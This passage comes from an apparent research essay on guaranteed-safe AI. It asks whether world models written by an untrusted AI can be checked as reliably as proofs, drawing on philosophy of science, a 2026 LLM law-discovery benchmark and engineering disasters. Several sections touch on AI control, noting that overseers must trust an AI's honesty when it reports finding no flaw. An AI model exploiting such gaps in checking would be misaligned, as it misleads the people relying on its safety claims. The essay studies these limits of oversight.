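All three projects relied on Newton's laws and quantities that engineers knew how to measure. Other uses of the method are similar. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists safety proofs for lift controllers, surgical robots, robotic factories and cars changing lanes. For biology, it lists only models that researchers had used the prover "to study".

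Rules simplified the models as much as physics did. Railways forbid trains to reverse without permission, limit how steep a track can be, and reserve a stretch of track for each train, so the model of one train doesn't have to predict what the others will do. Public bodies also maintain some of the facts the models depend on. *Formalization and Validation of Safety-Critical Requirements* (2010) notes that the European Railway Agency has managed changes to the ETCS specification since 2005. In the United States, a bulletin by Lauby (2020) allows railways to replace field tests of braking with laboratory models only if they have demonstrated the models' accuracy to the FRA. Regulators can accept a bad assumption, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX, but a modeller at least starts with rules and test results that others have examined.

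ACAS X operates in a less orderly environment. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the older collision avoidance system and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. A proof that assumes the pilot obeys the system doesn't cover cases where the pilot follows the controller instead.

For systems like these, the evidence suggests that modelling requires specialist knowledge more than exceptional scientific ability. The FRA had already listed the forces on a freight train, and the designers of ACAS X could explain why their system started with mild advice. An AI well behind the frontier could read such a list, though it might not know to ask the designers for their reasons. Fewer rules limit what can happen outside a railway. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies KeYmaera X to self-driving software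 and pairs the proof with a runtime monitor.

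## Why checking a model differs from checking a proof

If people could check a world model as easily as a computer checks a proof, it would hardly matter who wrote it. Even a weak or dangerous AI could propose one, because the check would reject any model that was wrong. Philosophers of science have long debated a similar question, whether the way someone arrives at an idea has any bearing on whether to believe it.

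### Finding an idea and justifying it

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makers of the Scientific Revolution such as Bacon, Descartes and Newton regarded producing a claim by the right method as the strongest justification it could have. Many twentieth-century philosophers separated producing a claim from justifying it. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. He illustrated this with the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he presents it in public. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, points out that for Reichenbach the public version may still contain logical errors, and that criticizing it is a further task.

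Karl Popper drew the separation more sharply. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he argued that how an idea occurs to someone is a question for psychology, and that logic is concerned only with testing the idea afterwards.

Norwood Hanson objected that scientists also reason before the tests, in a pattern called abduction. They observe something surprising, see that a certain kind of hypothesis would make it unsurprising, and conclude that this kind of hypothesis is worth pursuing. If a water tank holds less in the morning than it did the night before, a leak would explain it, but so would a faulty gauge or someone filling a bucket. Abduction doesn't explain how someone thought of a leak in the first place. Laudan, in *Why was the logic of discovery abandoned?*, therefore calls it a method for evaluating hypotheses, not for discovering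 them.

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, treated discovery as a search through possible answers, guided by rules of thumb. Downes describes him in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* as an early defender, against Popper, of the view that discovery is rational. Simon and his colleagues wrote a program, BACON, that looked for regularities in tables of numbers. Given each planet's distance from the sun, D, and the time it takes to go round, T, BACON found that T²/D³ is the same for all of them, which is Kepler's third law. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 times as long to go round, and 5.2³ and 11.86² are both about 141. BACON started with distance and time already chosen as the quantities worth comparing.

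Larry Laudan argued that in modern science, how someone invents a theory is irrelevant to its appraisal. McLaughlin replies in *Invention and Induction* that scientists also use plausibility arguments, which link invention to appraisal. A theory's origin is useful evidence only when tests leave some doubt about the theory. For example, an equation that an engineer derived from the laws of flow, and that then passed ten tests, is more credible than one that an AI picked out of ten thousand because it passed the same tests.

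### Why an untrusted AI can write proofs

Guaranteed safe AI separates finding a proof from checking it. An untrusted AI may search for a proof by any method, and a simple program then checks whether the proof is valid. Similarly, finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes some searching, but confirming it takes one multiplication, no matter who supplied the factors. Dalrymple and colleagues want the verifier to produce a certificate that others can audit.

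A proof can be checked conclusively from what is on the page, because each line either follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule or doesn't. Whether a world model is true depends partly on what its writer left out. On a mailing list about system safety, the software engineer Michael Jackson (2014, *Static Analysis*) wrote that formalizing the physical world compels people to omit much that they know, because they judge that the effects will be negligible. He agreed with another engineer that formalizing also raises questions people might otherwise neglect.

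### Whether anyone can verify a model of nature

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that verifying a model of a natural system is impossible. At the time, American agencies were using models to assess a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department of Energy had defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

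Proof works in closed systems, where symbols mean exactly what their definitions say. A model of groundwater is open because its builders measure the rock in a few places and estimate the rest, average over fine detail, and need further assumptions to interpret their instruments. Even if the model matches the data, a different model might match equally well, or two errors might have cancelled out. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of a person who promises to stay at home if it rains. Finding that person at home doesn't show that it is raining.

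Their logic is sound, but they accept that it counts equally against every scientific theory. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan criticizes arguments of this general kind for treating whatever is logically possible as reasonable to believe. Weisberg adds in *Validating Idealized Models* that many models were never meant to be true, so a theory of how evidence supports truth is a poor guide to judging them. Rykiel (1996) cites some ecologists who considered validation essential and others who considered it impossible.

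The positions are closer than they look. Oreskes and colleagues accept that many varied successes make a model more probable, and object mainly to the words "verified" and "validated", which discourage further scrutiny. Analysts working on Yucca Mountain had suggested that a model need only be adequate for its purpose, which was to show compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this assumes the regulations are adequate. Oreskes returned to the terminology in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models* (1998).

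Laudan's reply rules out far-fetched alternatives to a model, but ordinary ones still put a safety proof at risk. Suppose the street main can deliver 4 litres a second to the water tank, but half of that escapes through a crack before it reaches the valve. The tank model's limit of 2 litres a second then fits every reading. Once a crew repairs the crack, the full 4 litres a second reach the tank, and it can overflow between readings.

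### What the available checks miss

Modellers commonly set aside part of their data, fit the model to the rest, and test it on the part they set aside. The University of Leeds' *Validation And Verification*, a teaching page, calls a match with the real system's output the gold standard. Testing on held-out data exposes a model that has merely fitted the noise, but it can't expose a fault that affects both parts of the data.

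Modellers also tend to adjust their models to fit the data reserved for this test, so the data no longer provide an independent check. Oreskes and colleagues describe a two-step procedure in hydrology in which the second comparison usually goes badly and the modellers adjust the model again. A review of five later audits of such models found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Some modellers had misunderstood the system, and others had failed to foresee a change in it.

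An intervention is a stronger test because it separates causes from coincidences. Shutting the valve shows that the valve stops the flow, whatever the time of day. But experimenters learn only about the changes they try, and nobody would think to mend a crack they didn't know about. Conformance tests against recordings have a similar gap. A year of recordings from the tank would pass, because the level never rose by more than 10 litres between readings.

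Known laws can rule out a model without any new data. Water doesn't appear from nowhere, so a model in which the level rises by more than the inflow can account for must be wrong. But the law is consistent with a pipe that delivers at most 2 litres a second and with one that delivers at most 4. An experienced plumber might notice that a pipe of that width should deliver more than 2. Expert review can find an omission that no measurement has yet revealed, but it fails if the expert shares the modeller's assumption.

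The remaining option is to have a person or an AI look for cases where the model is wrong. This partly restores the advantage of proofs, because a counterexample is easy to confirm. If an AI reports that the tank overflows when the mains pressure doubles, an engineer can double the pressure and watch, without having to trust the AI. But if the AI says it found nothing, the engineer has to trust both its skill and its honesty. The search also has to involve the real tank, since a search inside the model covers only what the model allows.

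### Fit, validity and structure in SciLaws-Bench

A formula can predict held-out data well and still conflict with known science. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these two checks agree. Its benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, contains 118 problems from current research in six disciplines and draws on 381 papers, 291 candidate laws and about 8 million data points.

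Fourteen language models attempted two versions of each problem. In the real version, the language model receives existing data and looks for a formula that predicts better than the published ones. In the parallel version, the researchers changed a published formula, for example by adding a term for how rock absorbs earthquake waves, and built a simulator from the result. The language model starts without data and has to discover the new formula by running experiments.

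The real version has separate scores for fit and validity. When fit is measured by an error, the score is

1 − E/(2E₀),

where E is the formula's error on held-out data and E₀ is the error of the best published formula. Matching the published formula scores 0.5, halving its error scores 0.75, and doubling it scores 0. Validity is the share of scientific requirements from the literature that the formula meets, such as never giving a negative amount. It drops to zero if the formula conceals a lookup table or too many fitted numbers. In the parallel version, the score for hidden structure is 0.5 for recovering the published form and 1 for recovering all the new structure too.

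The table gives average scores, in per cent, for some of the strongest and smallest language models. The last column shows how many of the published formulas each model could write from memory.

| Language model | Fit | Validity | Hidden structure | Formulas recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51 | 83 | 72 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 81 | 59 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 82 | 58 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44 | 81 | 50 | 31 |
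| Kimi K3 | 47 | 79 | 48 | 29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 77 | 45 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37 | 72 | 43 | 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 | 56 | 33 | 15 |

GPT-6 leads GPT-5.5 by 14 points on hidden structure, but by only about 1 point on fit and on validity, and those two smaller differences could be due to chance. The newest capability gains therefore show up mainly in finding structure.

Fit was a poor guide to validity. Huang and colleagues compared every pair of language models whose formulas for the same problem fitted unequally well, 9,279 pairs in all. The better-fitting formula was also more valid in only 53.6 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50 per cent. When the fit scores differed by at least 0.4, the figure was 66.4 per cent.

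In a problem about how gold nuclei capture neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max produced the best-fitting formula. But the formula included an absorption peak at an energy where the data have none, and it met only two of the five requirements. Eight of the fourteen formulas for a property of the proton scored zero on fit, yet seven of those eight met every requirement. A modeller who used either check alone would have accepted some bad formulas.

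The list of requirements also has limits. It comes from the existing literature, so it may leave out something important, and a formula could lose marks for correctly contradicting accepted views.

### What the language models remembered

A language model may write down a formula from memory rather than infer it from the data. To measure this, Huang and colleagues described to each model only the quantities in a problem, with their units and typical ranges, and asked five times for the standard formula. They counted the formula as recalled if at least three answers matched it. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by all fourteen models and 46 by none. These formulas are much less familiar than textbook ones. Ten OpenAI models recalled 28 per cent of them on average, compared with 59 per cent of those in AI-Feynman, an older benchmark of textbook equations.

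Knowing a formula helped language models recover the published part of a law but hardly helped with the new part. When every model knew the formula, 92 per cent of attempts in the parallel version recovered the published form, compared with 61 per cent when none knew it. Only 12 to 13 per cent recovered the complete law, regardless of how familiar the formula was. For the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, all fourteen found the textbook form but none found the rest.

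In the real version, attempts beat the published formula 12 per cent of the time when every language model recalled it, and 36 per cent when none did. Language models may stop early when they recognize a formula, though some formulas may be famous because they are hard to improve on. For a world model, the textbook equation is a useful start, but a safety proof may depend on details of the particular system that the equation leaves out.

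### Choosing among candidate laws

A language model typically tries many formulas before submitting one. Huang and colleagues recovered these intermediate formulas for 66 of the real problems and scored them on the held-out data. Several weaker language models had found formulas about as good as the leading models' best, but then submitted worse ones. GPT-5.4-mini's best formula scored 0.14 higher on average than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04.

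Some of that loss is apparent only in hindsight, because the language models could not see the held-out data, and among many candidates one will do well on that data by luck. The comparison also covers only fit. But the difference between strong and weak language models is large enough to suggest a real difference in judgment. It also adds to what Unsatz showed, since Unsatz checked only the programs that agents submitted.

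GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake in a simulated version of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1958. It fitted an exponential curve, which was the right form, but then submitted a quadratic. The quadratic, extended back in time, has carbon dioxide falling until about 1932, whereas a growing exponential rises throughout. Looking at the curve outside the range of the data would have revealed the difference.

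More attempts did not solve the problem. The researchers had GPT-5.4-mini attempt every real problem 20 times and then choose among its answers, first within groups of five and then among the four winners. Going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the best available fit by 4.5 points and validity by 5.3, but the answers the model chose improved by less than 2 points on either measure. In 60 per cent of the groups of five, it passed over a formula that was at least as good as its choice on both measures and better on one, so it was not simply trading fit against validity.

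This weakens the plan of letting an untrusted AI propose world models while a simple check is used to decide which to accept. If an AI makes twenty attempts at a proof, one correct attempt is enough because the checker will find it, but somebody has to recognize the best of twenty world models. The strongest language models came closer to recognizing the best one, but using them to choose means trusting the AI that the check was supposed to restrain. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-6 could choose well among GPT-5.4-mini's formulas.

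There is evidence that a weaker system can do part of the checking. GPT-5.4-mini also served as the benchmark's judge of validity, and it agreed with the majority of five human experts on 92 per cent of 892 requirements. It judged at a higher reasoning setting than the language models under test and worked from a written list. A program can easily check whether a formula ever gives a negative amount of gas, but knowing which such requirements matter takes familiarity with the field. Much of the judgment therefore goes into writing the list, which people can write once and apply to thousands of candidates.

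### Whether cheap experiments could replace judgment

Experiments can settle some choices that a language model gets wrong. In the proton problem, GPT-5.4-mini fitted several kinds of curve to 37 measurements about equally well. At the far end of the range it had to predict, the curves gave values from 0.09 to 1.02. One measurement there, accurate to within 0.05, would have ruled out at least two of them. Software can find the point where candidates differ most without using any physics, as Yuh and colleagues' program did, but the measurement needed here requires a particle accelerator.

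Language models performed unequally even where experiments were very easy to run. In the parallel version, each model could choose roughly as many settings as there were data points in the original training set, and repeat each one up to three times. With the same allowance, GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42 per cent of problems and GPT-4o-mini in none. A larger allowance might have helped, but the weaker models also had to propose the right structure before an experiment could support it.

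Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Six conditions with ten settings each give a million combinations, which would take almost three years to test at a thousand a day. Some tests are also too dangerous to run. Nobody can safely test every new virus on people, for example.

Cheap experiments are therefore most useful once someone has listed the plausible models and the conditions that might matter. They can then replace much of the judgment needed to choose among the models. They help far less when the list omits a condition that matters. Ordinary readings from the tank would not reveal the cracked main, however many were taken. A pressure test of the pipe would reveal it, but someone would need to suspect the pipe before thinking to run the test.

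## Disasters caused by modelling assumptions

Official inquiries into disasters usually establish what the designers assumed, and often whether anyone had warned them, so they are useful evidence on whether bad models come from a lack of scientific ability. In the best-known cases, the modellers left out a mechanism, used a model outside its tested range, misjudged how people would react, or treated linked failures as independent.

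### A missing mechanism

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and fell four months later. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, relied on deflection theory, which describes how the cables and deck of a suspension bridge carry a load together. Engineers of the time treated wind as a steady sideways push. According to the state transport department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, the bridge was built to withstand a wind of 120 miles an hour but collapsed in a wind of 42.

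The main span was 2,800 feet long, but its deck was only 8 feet deep and its cables only 39 feet apart, so it twisted easily. Once it began to twist, its motion changed the force of the wind on it, and that force increased the twist. Engineers call this torsional flutter, though they still argue about the details. In a simplified equation for the angle of twist θ,

Iθ″ + (c − a)θ′ + kθ = M,

I is the deck's resistance to being turned, c is the friction that damps the motion, k is the stiffness and M is the steady push of the wind. The term a is the force that depends on the deck's motion, and it grows with the wind speed. A model that omits this term predicts that every twist dies away. If a is larger than c, the twist grows. If it grows by 5 per cent a cycle, a twist of 1 degree would reach 45 degrees after 78 cycles, or six and a half minutes at the 12 cycles a minute that an observer counted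 on the bridge.

Wind had destroyed several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. WSDOT quotes the engineering professor J. K. Finch, who wrote after the collapse that such motions were not new and "had simply been forgotten". Aircraft engineers had also published a theory of wing flutter by 1935.

People had doubts about this bridge too. *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (STRUCTURE, 2022) recounts that the state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had designed a bridge with 25-foot-deep trusses for $11 million, but the federal government would pay only for Moisseiff's cheaper one. Three reviewers wrote that they had no time to check the stresses and had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". A fourth recommended a wider deck but admitted that he wasn't qualified to analyse the design.

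But nobody is known to have predicted the fatal twisting. Even Eldridge said, after the deck had begun to bounce, that the motion was harmless. Federal investigators found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered (STRUCTURE, *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*), so the error was in the model's structure.

### Use outside the tested range

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Most of its navigation software came from Ariane 4, including code that converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format with a maximum value of 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions. They protected only four to save computing time, reasoning that the other three had either physical limits or a large margin of safety.

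That was true of Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large. The navigation computer shut down, as its designers had specified for any error. The backup computer could not take over because it ran the same software and had failed in the same way a twentieth of a second earlier. The calculation that caused the error served no purpose after lift-off.

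The project's engineers knew Ariane 5's planned trajectory, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that the partners had agreed to leave it out of the navigation system's requirements. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. A formal proof might have missed it, because a verifier given Ariane 4's velocity range could have correctly proved that the number always fits in 16 bits.

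The critical assumption at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was about the size of earthquakes. The operator, TEPCO, designed the plant in the 1960s for a tsunami 3.1 metres high, based on one that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that divided the sea off eastern Japan into segments and gave each a maximum earthquake based on past ones. For Fukushima, TEPCO assumed a magnitude of about 7.5. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0, releasing about 180 times as much energy, and the water at the plant reached 15.5 metres.

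TEPCO had calculated almost exactly this height three years earlier. A government body had concluded in 2002 that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, and in 2008 TEPCO's analysts estimated that one could cause a tsunami as high as 15.7 metres at the plant. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), the company did not act because there was no record of so large an earthquake off Fukushima, the civil engineers' society did not expect one, and TEPCO wanted more research. The council's committee found the lack of urgency puzzling, since TEPCO could have moved pumps or raised the emergency generators without rebuilding the harbour. It accepted that such measures might not have been enough.

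The Onagawa plant survived, though it was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) describes how the plant's planners interviewed local people in 1968 and concluded that a tsunami there would probably be about 3 metres high. But they also knew of great tsunamis in 869 and 1611, and couldn't tell how high the water had come, so they put the plant at 14.8 metres. In 2002 the plant's operator applied the same method as TEPCO, but with earthquakes of magnitude 8.3 and 8.6, and got a tsunami height of 13.6 metres. In 2011 the ground sank by 1 metre and the tsunami reached 13 metres, which left 80 centimetres to spare.

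Onagawa lies nearer to the sources of known great tsunamis, so its planners had an easier case to make. Still, the two companies used the same method and got very different answers because they assumed different earthquakes were possible. Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that TEPCO should have assumed at least magnitude 8.2, since a well-known Japanese paper had long warned that the last large earthquake on a fault may not be the largest it can produce.

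### Wrong expectations about people

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. When Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS did this by mistake, it followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it immediately. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the rating determined how strict the safety requirements were.

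Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator that reproduced only the tail movement MCAS would cause. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains that this left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the two flights that crashed, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS but also made the pilot's control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to work out which of several emergencies they were facing. On the first, a Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed. The second, an Ethiopian Airlines flight, crashed the following March after its crew had apparently switched the system off and on again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

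The previous crew to fly the same Lion Air aircraft faced the same fault, eventually turned MCAS off and landed safely. Pilots could therefore respond as Boeing assumed, but a safety case had to rely on them doing so every time. By contrast, the proofs for ACAS X allowed for pilots who took 5 seconds to respond and moved the wrong way first. If a model of MCAS had allowed for pilots who failed to find the right procedure, it could not have proved the system safe, because one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and Boeing would have had to change the design.

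A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had said that the available methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". Commercial interests may also have mattered. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how Boeing rejected a warning light for MCAS and planned to play down the system.

### Failures that happen together

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American investment fund that bought bonds it considered cheap and bet against similar ones it considered expensive, expecting their prices to converge. It made many such bets in different countries, and its models assigned an extremely low probability to large losses on many of them at once. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.8 billion of its own money, and that August it held more than $125 billion of assets, so a 4 per cent fall in their value would have ruined it.

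In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Frightened investors around the world sold risky assets and bought safe ones, and most of LTCM's bets lost money at the same time. Other firms had copied these bets, and their selling pushed prices further against the fund. LTCM had lost about 90 per cent of its capital by late September, when 14 banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse. In 1999 a US government working group concluded that the fund's holdings had been less diversified than the fund had assumed.

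Long-Term Capital Management had capable partners, two of whom, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, had won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. The partners would also have known that markets can fall together, as share prices around the world did in October 1987.

Rating agencies made a similar mistake about American mortgages. Banks had bundled thousands of home loans and sold slices of the income. Owners of the safest slice lost money only after losses had wiped out the other slices, so its risk depended on how likely the loans were to default together.

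Suppose a bundle contains 100 equal loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and the safest slice loses money if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, that happens about 0.08 per cent of the time. Now suppose that house prices hold up in nine cases out of ten, and 5 per cent of loans default, but in the tenth case prices fall across the country and 55 per cent default. The chance for each loan is still

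0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%.

If loan defaults have a correlation of 0.25 instead of being independent, the chance that two particular loans both default rises only from 1 per cent to 3.25 per cent. But the safest slice loses money about 10 per cent of the time, more than 100 times as often as it would with independent defaults. Adding more loans would make the slice safer only if the defaults were independent.

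The rating agency Moody's had little data on how mortgage securities might fail together. One of its managers, Gary Witt, told the official US inquiry into the financial crisis that Moody's had made up the correlations. After house prices fell across the country, Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Some investors had predicted this and made fortunes by betting against the securities.

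Engineers can also overlook a single cause that would make several redundant parts fail together. Ariane 5's two navigation computers ran the same software, so having two protected against a random fault in one but not against a software fault. At Fukushima Daiichi, one flood disabled 12 of the 13 emergency generators.

### Errors of calculation

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. Its 24-bit numbers could not represent a tenth exactly, so each count was about 0.000000095 seconds short. After the battery had run for 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds, so the radar looked for the Scud 687 metres from the right place.

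A verifier could catch this kind of error, because it concerns what a program does with numbers. But GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US government's auditors, shows that an assumption was also involved. The Army had designed the Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours, and after 8 hours the radar would have been off by only 55 metres. Israeli users had reported the growing error two weeks before the attack. The Army corrected the software, but the new version arrived the day after the attack. The Army had also warned users against "very long run times", but it didn't tell them how long was too long, because it assumed nobody would run a battery for that long.

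The loss of the Sleipner A platform, also in 1991, falls between a calculation error and a false assumption. Its hollow concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord in August after a wall cracked. Engineers had calculated the forces with the finite element method, in which a computer divides a structure into small pieces and solves simplified equations for each. The result was inaccurate where the cells of the base met. According to an account based on a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, the analysis underestimated the shear stresses by 47 per cent, and the loss came to about $700 million.

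The equations for the concrete were adequate, and the computer solved the simplified version it was given. The error came from how the engineers divided the structure into pieces. A proof based on those pieces would have repeated the error, but a program that bounded the difference between the simplified version and the original equations could have found it. The engineers could also have found it by repeating the calculation with smaller pieces to see whether the answer changed, which is a routine check. Ramsay Maunder Associates' *NBC Number 06* (2016) adds that an engineer can often predict from experience where the stresses will be greatest.

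*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) identifies a second error, besides the method, in the arrangement of the steel reinforcement. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, steel bars half a metre longer would have let the joint withstand about 20 metres more water. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, later tested eight full-scale sections, and Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the tests confirmed the cause.

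### Whether a more capable modeller would have prevented them

The table classifies the cases where the main fault was an assumption. The last column gives a check that people could have made at the time.

| Case | Kind of failure | Who had better information | What could have exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows | Missing mechanism | Specialists in wing flutter; anyone who had studied earlier bridge failures | A wind-tunnel test before construction |
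| Ariane 5 | Outside the tested range | The project's own engineers | A simulated flight with the real navigation computer |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Outside the tested range | TEPCO's analysts; the planners at Onagawa | Using the largest earthquake that nobody could rule out |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Wrong human behaviour | The 2002 study, in general terms | A simulator test with all the warnings active |
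| LTCM | Wrong dependence | Traders who remembered 1987 | A calculation in which every bet loses at once |
| Mortgage ratings | Wrong dependence | Investors who bet against the securities | A calculation with falling prices nationwide |

The Tacoma Narrows collapse is the best argument for a more capable modeller, because someone had to connect a bridge deck with an aircraft wing. Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, began wind-tunnel tests only after workers had noticed the deck moving. He used the results to recommend rounded panels along the deck's sides, and the steel for them was on order when the bridge fell. A modern language model that had read about both bridges and wings could probably have suggested the connection, since that takes wide reading more than frontier-level judgment.

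Greater scientific ability would have helped little with Ariane 5 and Fukushima. The people responsible already had Ariane 5's trajectory and the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate for Fukushima, but decided not to use them. A better scientist at TEPCO might have argued for the estimate more persuasively, but the company could still have asked for more studies.

A formal world model might have made these assumptions harder to overlook. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that although the partners had agreed on which variables to leave unprotected, the volume of documents effectively hid the decision from outside reviewers. A safety proof for Fukushima would have had to state that no earthquake would exceed magnitude 7.5, and a seismologist could have challenged that. But the reviewers of the Tacoma bridge could easily see that it was narrow, and most of them deferred to Moisseiff's reputation. People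 might defer in the same way to an AI that was usually right.

### How representative the famous cases are

These disasters give a biased sample of modelling assumptions. Engineers also used deflection theory to design the Golden Gate Bridge, which still stands. There is no inquiry when an omission does no harm, or when a brilliant engineer notices a missing mechanism in time. Studying only famous disasters may therefore lead us to underestimate how often exceptional judgment matters.

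Investigators also know which warning turned out to be right. Between 2002 and 2009, TEPCO had several official or updated estimates of tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi, ranging from 4.7 to 6.1 metres, as well as the much higher ones from 2008. TEPCO could have defended the lower figures as predictions of the most likely tsunami, but to set a safe limit it needed a reason to exclude the higher ones. Its reason was mainly that no earthquake of the kind they assumed was on record off Fukushima.

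Broader studies suggest that errors made before anyone writes the software are common. A 1995 analysis of 34 control-system incidents by Britain's Health and Safety Executive attributed 44 per cent mainly to faulty specifications and 15 per cent to design and implementation. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found that ill-defined requirements were a recurring problem in American military software, and that some teams had tested their systems against inaccurate models. Neither study separates false assumptions about the world from other specification faults, or estimates how many errors a more capable modeller would have caught.

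## Expert knowledge that is not written down

TEPCO's tsunami estimate and Ariane 5's trajectory were on record before the disasters, but some of what experienced modellers know is not written down anywhere, so neither a newcomer nor an AI can look it up. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He began with the example of a familiar face, which people can pick out among a thousand without being able to say how (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, 2026).

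If modelling depends heavily on tacit knowledge, reading every paper on a subject won't make someone a good modeller. Some of the best evidence on how much science depends on tacit knowledge comes from researchers who tried to copy one another's equipment.

### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, and later at five in North America. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff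 exchanges.

Some gaps in the literature were deliberate. One of the Canadians said that an article contained "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other gaps arose because the builders didn't know what mattered. One laboratory's success depended on its transformer's inductance (how strongly it resists changes in current), which scientists at the time thought insignificant. The leads to a capacitor also had to be short because of inductance, but Collins explains in Physics Today's *Q&A* that the circuit diagram did not show this.

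A circuit diagram is a model that treats wires as having no length. A 30-centimetre wire has an inductance of roughly 0.3 microhenries. If the current in it rises by 1 amp in a thousandth of a second, the voltage across the wire is 0.0003 volts, which an engineer can ignore. If the current rises by 1,000 amps in a ten-millionth of a second, the voltage is 3,000 volts. Anyone can do this calculation, but they first have to suspect that the wire's inductance matters.

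Researchers also learned from experience which details didn't matter. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built a working laser with aluminium banister rail.

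### Measuring sapphire

The quality factor of a crystal, Q, describes how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted a material with a high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years a Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody in the West had measured more than about 50 million. The samples vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, a vibration takes about 53 minutes to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size if Q is 400 million, but under 7 minutes if Q is 50 million.

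*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) describes how a Glasgow group matched Russian measurements of Q in sapphire. The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread, sets it vibrating and watches the vibration fade. A slower fade means a higher Q, so any energy that leaks into the thread or the clamp makes Q look lower than it is. The Glasgow scientists spent a week in Moscow in 1998. A Russian whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. In June 1999, after Chekhov had returned for another week, they measured a Q above 100 million.

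The group had learned to use a very short thread. A diagram in a Russian book showed this, but a reader could assume the drawing was only schematic. According to the book, a fatty film on the thread was also important, but it didn't specify how much fat to use. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. Above all, the group learned patience. They used to accept a value once several runs agreed, whereas Chekhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

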